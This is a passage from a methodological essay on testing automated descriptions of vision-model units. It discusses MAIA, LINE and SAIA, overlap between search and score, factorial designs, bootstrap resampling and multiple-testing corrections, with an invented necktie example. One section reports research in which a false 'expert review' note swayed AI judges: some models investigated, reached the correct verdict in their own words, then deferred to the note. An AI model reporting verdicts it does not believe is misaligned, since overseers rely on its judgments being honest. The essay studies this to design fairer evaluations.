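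A further check used photographs instead of generated images. People read a description and picked which of four sets of photographs strongly activated the unit, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Across the three models, they were right 65 to 79 percent of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 48 to 66 percent with MILAN's and 70 to 85 percent with those of human experts. This is good evidence that MAIA's descriptions are more useful than MILAN's. But the three wrong sets contained random photographs, so the task could rarely have shown whether "necktie" or "man in a suit" was the more accurate description.

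Designing experiments doesn't guarantee better descriptions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that explains what parts of language models do. It made about 14 tool calls per part, but its explanations matched published ones about as well as those from a system that read one fixed set of results in a single pass.

Even that agreement was weak evidence that the agent's experiments were good, because the language model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the six published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. A vision agent might similarly guess "necktie" from the top photographs and learn nothing from its experiments. Some published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one part as attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42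 percent of 150 examples. Artificial units avoid doubtful reference answers, but an agent can still guess what they respond to.

### When the search and the score overlap

Picking the best of many candidates partly selects for luck. Suppose 20 descriptions of a unit all have a true mean activation of 5, and the average over five generated pictures has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 averages will be about 6.9. On new pictures, the winner would average about 5, so the final test should never reuse the pictures from the search.

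Testing a description on new images doesn't remove the bias if the test uses the same measure as the search. Kopf and colleagues, for example, scored INVERT on AUC, which INVERT also uses to choose its labels. The overlap is partial, because INVERT calculates AUC on labelled photographs, while their test, CoSy, calculates it on generated images. A fairer comparison would add a measure that none of the methods being compared maximises.

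LINE shares more with the CoSy benchmark, since both use Stable Diffusion XL and reward high activations on generated pictures. For each unit, Zaigrajew and colleagues start a scoreboard with ten ImageNet labels, five with high activations and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a language model adds a concept related to the best entries, and the concept's score is the unit's mean activation on five generated pictures. The language model then adds a summary of the top three concepts, and the highest-scoring entry becomes the unit's description.

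This overlap can favour a description even when chance plays no part. If Stable Diffusion XL nearly always includes a dark suit when it draws a necktie, "necktie" will score well for a suit unit during the search and again in the benchmark, however many new pictures the tester generates.

To measure the effect of the shared generator, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE's search with a different generator, FLUX.1, and left the benchmark unchanged. The table shows averages over six models. The last column gives the best older method on each measure.

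| Measure | Search with the benchmark's generator | Search with FLUX.1 | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| MAD | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.74 |
| Correlation on photographs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in all six models but stayed above the older methods' scores. MAD dropped below the best older method's score in one model, a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The correlation, which involves no generated pictures, barely changed, so FLUX.1 didn't seem to produce worse descriptions. The shared generator therefore seems to account for about 0.02 of LINE's 0.11 lead in AUC.

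Even after the generator is swapped, LINE still searches for descriptions that produce high activations on generated pictures, and CoSy gives high scores to such descriptions. Compared with the best label in the starting vocabulary, LINE's search raised AUC by 0.05 on average but the correlation by only 0.002. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that their search score is aligned with AUC and MAD, and suggest that a different target might work better in future versions.

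In MAIA's main evaluation, the agent experimented with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the final test used DALL-E 3, so the two did not share a generator. Rott Shaham and colleagues later gave the agent DALL-E 3 too. The average on activating images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but fell slightly for DINO. They attribute the improvement to a better tool, which is plausible because the older generator often failed to follow instructions. But the agent was now using the same generator as the final test, which could also explain the improvement.

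### When the judge knows the hypothesis

A judge has to decide whether each picture contains a necktie and what the images that activate the unit have in common. A judge who already believes the unit tracks neckties may mistake any dark strip of cloth on a shirt for one. If the judge also knows which images activated the unit, these mistakes will tend to favour the description.

Access to evidence may not be enough to prevent this. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied language models that judge whether another agent has completed a task, such as moving a database or fixing a bug. The judges could run code and inspect the results. Brown and colleagues added a note with the false claim that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40 percent of verdicts that had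 been correct without it.

In 67 to 75 percent of these reversals by the two Claude models among the judges, the model investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Both models also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, so requiring them to look harder might not have helped.

A note stating that a fault was present influenced the judge far more than a note asking it to check for one. Even a hedged remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten. These experiments didn't involve vision units, so the rates may not carry over, but the results are still a reason to ask an image checker "Is there a necktie?" without adding that the unit is known to respond to neckties.

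### An agent that tests its own conclusion

SAIA, the agent in Li and colleagues' *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, has much the same tools as MAIA but must test its conclusion before it finishes. Given a detector for some object, it looks for anything else that raises the detector's score. A tie detector, for example, might give a higher score when a man wears the tie.

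Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of a language model writes ten prompts that should give high scores and ten that should give low scores. All twenty include the object being detected. To test whether a tie detector depends on the wearer being a man, the high set could show men in ties and the low set women in ties. The low set is much closer to the high set than MAIA's red buses are. The model makes its predictions before the images are scored.

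If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts another round. Its instructions present the failed conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist" and tell it to group all high-scoring images together, whichever set they came from. SAIA can take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial detectors with 18 kinds of known preference. Each combines an object detector with a second program that lowers the score unless a condition holds, such as a detected tie being red or worn by a man. They measured how often a conclusion about a detector correctly predicted whether an image would score high or low. SAIA's accuracy generally rose with each round and exceeded that of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It also exceeded the best of ten independent runs of that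 agent, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

This measure closely resembles the test that SAIA must pass before it stops, so it may overstate SAIA's performance. In a more independent check, another language model judged which of two conclusions was closer to the detector's known preference. For detectors with strong preferences, it chose SAIA's conclusion about 60 percent of the time against each alternative, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This suggests that SAIA has a real but modest advantage.

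SAIA's advantage depended on the kind of preference. Li and colleagues built ten more detectors, each with two conditions. Five gave a full score only if both conditions held, and SAIA found both in four of these. The other five gave a full score if either condition held, and SAIA found both in only one. The MAIA-style agent did not find both conditions in any of the ten.

SAIA's difficulty with "either" follows from Klayman and Ha's analysis. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to benches that are wooden or on a beach, and the agent concludes "wooden". All ten wooden benches score high, and most of the ten metal benches score low unless several happen to be on a beach. The conclusion passes even though it leaves out benches on a beach that aren't wooden. An agent that tests "necktie" on a unit that responds to neckties or cupcakes can pass in the same way.

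Li and colleagues also studied a bias in the image generator, which almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". They tested a tie detector that relies on men, replacing "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in different proportions. SAIA found the detector's reliance on men at every proportion, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If every image of a tie also includes a man, the agent can't tell whether the detector's response to ties depends on the man.

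Finally, they used photographs to check SAIA's conclusions about two widely used vision models. For all five objects tested, the average score was again higher when the attribute was present, but the size of the difference changed. The YOLOv8 detector scores pedestrians higher at crosswalks, and this difference grew from 0.21 on generated images to 0.42 on photographs. For wine glasses in CLIP, the difference shrank from 0.06 to 0.01, so a preference that looks clear in generated images may hardly matter in photographs.

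### Which remedies have evidence

LINE's AUC fell when the generators no longer matched, which is direct evidence for using a different generator in the final test. This remedy is incomplete, because two generators can share a bias, such as drawing ties on men. Photographs are a better check where suitable ones exist, and SAIA's results show that using them can change the estimated size of an effect.

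The evidence for fixing predictions in advance comes from SAIA, which also uses closely matched images, feedback and repeated rounds. Li and colleagues compared the full system with simpler agents, so nobody knows how much the advance predictions contribute. The number of attempts also needs a limit. If a wrong description has a 10 percent chance of passing each test, and the agent makes up to ten attempts, each with a new set of images, the chance that some wrong description passes is as high as 65 percent. The agent's last successful test is therefore a poor final result, and the tester should check the final description on one more set of images, generated after the agent has stopped.

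Blind judging has only indirect support in this field. Brown and colleagues measured how much a misleading note harms judging in other tasks. They found that simple countermeasures reduced but did not remove the harm, and sometimes discarded helpful corrections. Withholding the hypothesis is therefore safer than telling a judge to ignore it. MAIA includes a blind describer, but Rott Shaham and colleagues didn't test how MAIA performs without it.

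Asking a separate model for rival descriptions is still only a proposal. SAIA has a second model, but it receives the agent's conclusion and writes tests only for that. A model shown the top photographs but not the favoured description would be a better source of rivals. Li and colleagues suggest a branching search that makes the agent look for a unit's other preferences after finding one. This could help with units that have several triggers, but they haven't tested it.

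A tester who has a rival description can generate images that fit one description but not the other. For "necktie" and "man in a suit", these are a tie on a hanger and a suit with an open collar, the images that had the most extreme likelihood ratios. For "black cat" and "cat", the only such images are cats of other colours, which a tester who starts from "black cat" is unlikely to generate. MAIA's pooled prompts are a partial version of this remedy, but no experiment has measured how many wrong descriptions the remedy would detect on its own.

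## A complete test of one description, worked with numbers

Each previous test checks for one weakness in a description. The example below combines these tests for the necktie unit. All of its activations and counts are invented.

### The ordinary test

The unit's activation averages 8.0 on fifty pictures generated from the prompt "necktie" and 1.0 on random photographs. The standard deviation is 2 in both sets, so MAD is (8.0 − 1.0)/2 = 3.5. If the activations in both sets follow bell curves, AUC is about 0.99. Both scores are about as good as the averages of the best description methods.

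Nearly every tie in the fifty pictures is worn by a man whose face is visible, so the unit could be responding to the tie, the face, or a combination of the two.

### Separating the tie from the face

A factorial design varies two or more things independently and measures every combination. A tie and a face can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations, and the tester makes 50 pictures of each. In the pictures without a face, a headless shop mannequin can wear the clothes, so that a shirt and jacket appear in all four sets. The table gives the average activations.

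| | Face | No face |
|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| No necktie | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The effect of the tie is the average of the two cells with a tie minus the average of the two without:

$$E_{\text{tie}}=\frac{8.0+2.0}{2}-\frac{7.0+1.0}{2}=1.0.$$

The effect of the face compares the columns in the same way:

$$E_{\text{face}}=\frac{8.0+7.0}{2}-\frac{2.0+1.0}{2}=6.0.$$

The interaction measures whether the tie matters more when a face is present. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a textbook chapter, defines it as half the difference between the tie's effect with a face and its effect without one:

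$$I=\frac{1}{2}\big[(8.0-7.0)-(2.0-1.0)\big]=0.$$

A tie adds 1.0 whether or not there is a face, and a face adds 6.0 whether or not there is a tie. The unit mainly tracks faces, and the description "necktie" named something that appears with them.

The ordinary test could not have revealed this, because it compared only pictures with both a face and a tie to pictures with neither. The difference between those two groups, 7.0, is the sum of the face and tie effects, so it can't show how much each contributes. Faces without ties have an AUC of 0.98 against the pictures with neither, almost as high as the original 0.99, while ties without faces have an AUC of only 0.64.

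*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example of such a mistake. A model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. A doctor who trusted the label could choose a harmful treatment. Varying the opacity and the markings independently would expose the error in the same way.

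### When the tie and the face interact

The next table shows three other units that would get exactly the same MAD of 3.5 in the ordinary test.

| Tie and face | Tie alone | Face alone | Neither | Effect of tie | Effect of face | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |

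The unit in the top row responds only when a necktie and a face are both present, which supports the description "a necktie worn by a person whose face is visible". The unit in the middle row responds when either is present, so it is better described as "necktie or face". Only the unit in the bottom row fits the description "necktie".

The top two units have identical main effects, and only the interaction distinguishes them. Their tie effect of 3.5 is misleading because it averages a rise of 7.0 in one situation with no rise in the other. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test two treatments in one trial. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that such a trial can give biased estimates if one treatment changes the effect of the other. A tester should therefore report all four averages.

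An interaction can also arise when the network replaces negative values with zero in its last step. For example, a unit might start at −6 and add 7 for a tie and 7 for a face. Its value is then 8 with both, 1 with either alone and −6 with neither, so there is no interaction. Replacing −6 with zero produces an interaction of 3.0. The description "a necktie worn by a person whose face is visible" is right for the final activation, although the unit only adds two signals and applies a threshold.

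### How many pictures the test needs

With $m$ independent pictures in each of $2^k$ cells and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the textbook chapter gives the variance of any effect as $4\sigma^2/(m2^k)$. For the necktie unit, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\times2^2}{50\times4}}\approx0.28.$$

The 95 percent interval for the tie's effect therefore runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. The effect is 3.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0004, so the tie almost certainly affects the unit's response.

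But the p-value is only evidence about whether the effect is zero. With 5,000 pictures per cell, the standard error would be 0.03, and even an effect of 0.1 would be significant, though a unit with so small an effect would in practice be a face unit. Whether "necktie" is a good description depends on the size of the effect, and here the tie accounts for only a seventh of the 7.0 difference in the ordinary test.

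Rejecting a description can also take fewer pictures than establishing a small effect. With 16 pictures per cell, the interval for the tie's effect would run from roughly 0 to 2. The tester could not be confident that the tie has any effect, but could still conclude that its effect is much smaller than the face's.

### Why fifty pictures from one prompt are not fifty tests

The standard error of 0.28 assumes that the pictures are independent. Fifty pictures from the prompt "a man wearing a necktie" may all show a dark silk tie, a white shirt and an office. If that kind of tie happens to activate the unit, all fifty pictures will activate it.

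Researchers who play recorded calls to animals have the same problem. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to such work with primates, points out that testing 40 animals with one recording of each of two call types supports conclusions only about those two recordings. It recommends using a different recording for each trial.

Brain imaging studies have often ignored this. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare a claim about the words "chair", "house" and "tree" with a claim about nouns. The second claim requires an analysis that treats the words as a sample from all nouns. When they reanalysed published data this way, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 percent in most datasets. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli. Making more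 pictures from the same few prompts has a similar effect, because it makes the results for those prompts more precise but adds little information about neckties in general.

A formula from survey research shows how much information the repetition costs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between pictures from the same prompt and $n$ is the number of pictures per prompt, the variance of an average is larger than for independent pictures by a factor of

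$$1+\rho(n-1).$$

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, applies this formula to repeated measurements of one item. The table applies it to 50 pictures per cell, with $\rho=0.3$ and separate prompts for each cell.

| Prompts per cell | Pictures per prompt | Equivalent independent pictures | Standard error of the tie's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 1.12 |
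| 5 | 10 | 14 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 5 | 23 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.28 |

With one prompt per cell, the tie's effect of 1.0 is smaller than its standard error. More pictures per prompt would barely reduce that error: 5,000 pictures from ten prompts, 500 from each, give only about as much precision as 33 independent pictures.

The correlation varies from case to case, so the tester has to measure it or use a method that allows for it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined tests that ask language models several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10 percent on another.

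### Resampling by prompt

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For the necktie test, it should draw prompts, each with all its pictures. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples related test items as whole groups.

It helps to build the four cells from a common list of scenes, such as a railway platform, a kitchen and a courtroom. Each scene appears in four versions, with a man or a headless mannequin, and with or without a tie. The tester then proceeds as follows:

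1. Write about 50 scenes and generate one or more pictures for each version.
2. Draw 50 scenes at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each scene brings all four versions with it.
3. Calculate the two effects and the interaction from the scenes drawn.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval for each effect.

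An example with five scenes, far too few for a real test, shows what this can reveal. The tie's effects are −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.6, which average 1.0. About a third of the draws leave out the last scene, and the average in those draws is never above 0.3. The interval is therefore wide, and the tester should look at the pictures from the fifth scene, where the tie might have a cartoon face printed on it.

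Using the same scenes in every cell cancels whatever a scene contributes to all four pictures, but not differences between scenes in how much the tie matters. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* reports that ignoring this kind of variation leads to too many false positives, even when the variation is small. Resampling whole scenes accounts for it.

In *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex*, Solyga and Keller add a second step to the bootstrap, resampling recording sites and then the neurons within each site. A tester with several pictures per version could likewise resample scenes and then pictures. Neither the one-step nor the two-step bootstrap works well with a handful of scenes. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5 percent false positive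 rate have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent.

### Testing thousands of units

A tester might run the necktie test on all 10,000 units of a layer. If ties affect 100 of them and the test detects every one, about 495 of the other 9,900 will also pass at a 5 percent significance level. More than four fifths of the units that pass would be false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that uncorrected tests could likewise make most discoveries false in a language model's SAE with 32,000 features.

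The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, and the necktie unit's p-value of 0.0004 fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

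$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\,q,$$

where $i$ is its place in the order, $M$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the share of false results the tester will accept. That result and all those before it pass. With $q=0.05$, a p-value of 0.0004 passes if at least 100 other units have smaller ones. This suits a search for candidates, while Bonferroni suits a claim about one particular unit found in such a search.

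In BrainTRACE's significance tests, Golbari and colleagues calculated each p-value from how a region's own concept ranked among unrelated ones:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unrelated concepts that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of unrelated concepts}}.$$

With 260 tests at the 5 percent level, about 13 would pass by chance even if no region were specific. That is a small share of the 173 passes with generated distractors, but it could account for about a quarter of the 47 passes with measured distractors. The smallest p-value the method can give with 99 unrelated concepts is 0.01, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for thousands of units.

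Correcting for multiple tests only guards against chance results. With 500 independent pictures per cell, the necktie unit's tie effect would easily pass even the Bonferroni threshold, but "necktie" would still be the wrong name for the unit.

### Testing many descriptions

Trying many descriptions on one unit creates a similar problem. *evalci* corrects for every comparison made, not just those the user reports, and a tester should likewise count the descriptions that failed.

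Yan and colleagues derive a limit on how far measured scores can stray from the true ones when a method chooses among a fixed set of candidates. For AUC, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2p(1-p)n}}$$

for every candidate, where $|C|$ is the number of candidates, $n$ is the number of images and $p$ is the share that show the concept. With 50 concept images among 50,000 and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.19 for one description and 0.37 for 20,000. Actual errors are usually much smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. Adding candidates costs fairly little, but a small number of concept images costs a lot. The formula doesn't cover an agent that invents new descriptions after seeing the results.

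Yan and colleagues also use the bootstrap to check whether a description is stable. They resample the photographs 100 times, run the description method on each sample, and collect the most frequent descriptions until they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. On units of a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable descriptions than CLIP-Dissect, which returned a wider range of words, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

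A description that stays the same across samples can still be wrong, because the samples all come from the same photographs, in which ties and faces appear together. The list of descriptions the method returns is more useful as a source of rival explanations to test. If the method returns "necktie" in 60 runs, "suit" in 25 and "chin" in 10, the tester should also vary suits and chins independently of the tie.

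### Completing the design

Before measuring anything, the tester fixes a rule for rejecting the description. A reasonable rule for "necktie" is that adding a tie must raise the activation by at least 3.5, half the difference in the ordinary test, both with and without a face. If the interval for either rise lies entirely below 3.5, the tester rejects the description. If both intervals lie entirely above 3.5, the description passes this stage. Any other result is undecided, and the tester needs new scenes. One half is an arbitrary choice, but fixing it in advance prevents the tester from choosing a threshold that suits the result.

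With 50 independent pictures per cell, each rise has a standard error of 0.4. For the necktie unit, both rises are 1.0, with intervals from about 0.2 to 1.8, so the description "necktie" clearly fails. The rule would also reject that description for the unit that needs both a tie and a face and for the unit that responds to either.

The next step is to check every picture for a tie and for a face, because mistakes can create false effects. A perfect necktie unit would have an activation of 8 on every tie and 1 on everything else. If ten of the 50 "face alone" pictures contain a tie, that cell averages 2.4 instead of 1. The face then seems to have an effect of 0.7, more than twice the standard error of 0.28. Even correct pictures only approximate the design. Hesse and colleagues note that nobody can add or remove a concept in a natural image without affecting the rest of it. For instance,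 replacing a man with a mannequin also removes his hands.

Distractors, removal edits and ordinary photographs then provide separate checks. The necktie unit responds at 1.2 to a scarf on a mannequin and at 6.9 to a swimmer's portrait. The table gives the remaining results and compares each removal with a control edit of the same size.

| Test | Necktie | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in activation after removal | 0.9 | 5.8 |
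| Present in photographs with activation above 8 | 19 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Present in photographs with activation from 4 to 8 | 4 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Present in photographs with activation from 1 to 4 | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

All of these results favour "face". The lowest range is less clear because 19 of its 30 photographs show no face. The tester should look for something else that those 19 share.

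Finally, the tester runs the same pictures through units whose function is known. An output unit such as ImageNet's "Windsor tie" is convenient, but a large face effect there would be ambiguous, because the pictures might be faulty or the classifier might have learned to use faces as evidence of ties. Artificial units built from detection programs, like those used to test MAIA, are easier to interpret. The test should give "necktie" for a tie detector and "face" for a face detector. If it doesn't, the result for the hidden unit can't be trusted.

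### From results to a revised description

The next table lists results that a full test of "necktie" might produce and the wording that each would support.

| Result | Revised description |
|---|---|
| Ties raise the activation with or without a face, distractors do not, and active photographs show ties | "Necktie" |
| Faces have a large effect and ties a small one | "Face" |
| Only a tie and a face together activate the unit | "Necktie worn by a person whose face is visible" |
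| A tie or a face is enough | "Necktie or face" |
| Bow ties and scarves activate the unit as much as neckties | "Neckwear" |
| Dark silk ties activate the unit and knitted ones do not | "Dark silk necktie" |
| Striped ties and striped cushions activate the unit, and plain ties do not | "Stripes" |
| Ties pass every generated test, but many active photographs show cupcakes | "Necktie or cupcake" |
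| Adding a tie to an open collar lowers the activation | "Shirt collar without a necktie" |
| Strong activations come with ties, and weak ones have nothing in common | "Necktie, at high activations only" |
| All four cells activate the unit equally | None yet: test the shirt and jacket |
| Generated ties activate the unit and photographed ties do not | None yet: compare the two kinds of picture |

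A revised description needs its own test on new pictures. In this example, every face came with hair, skin and a living body, and the mannequins had none of these. The next design could vary faces, hair and bare hands independently, which gives eight cells. With 25 pictures in each cell, the total is still 200, and the standard error of each effect stays at 0.28 because every picture contributes to all three comparisons.
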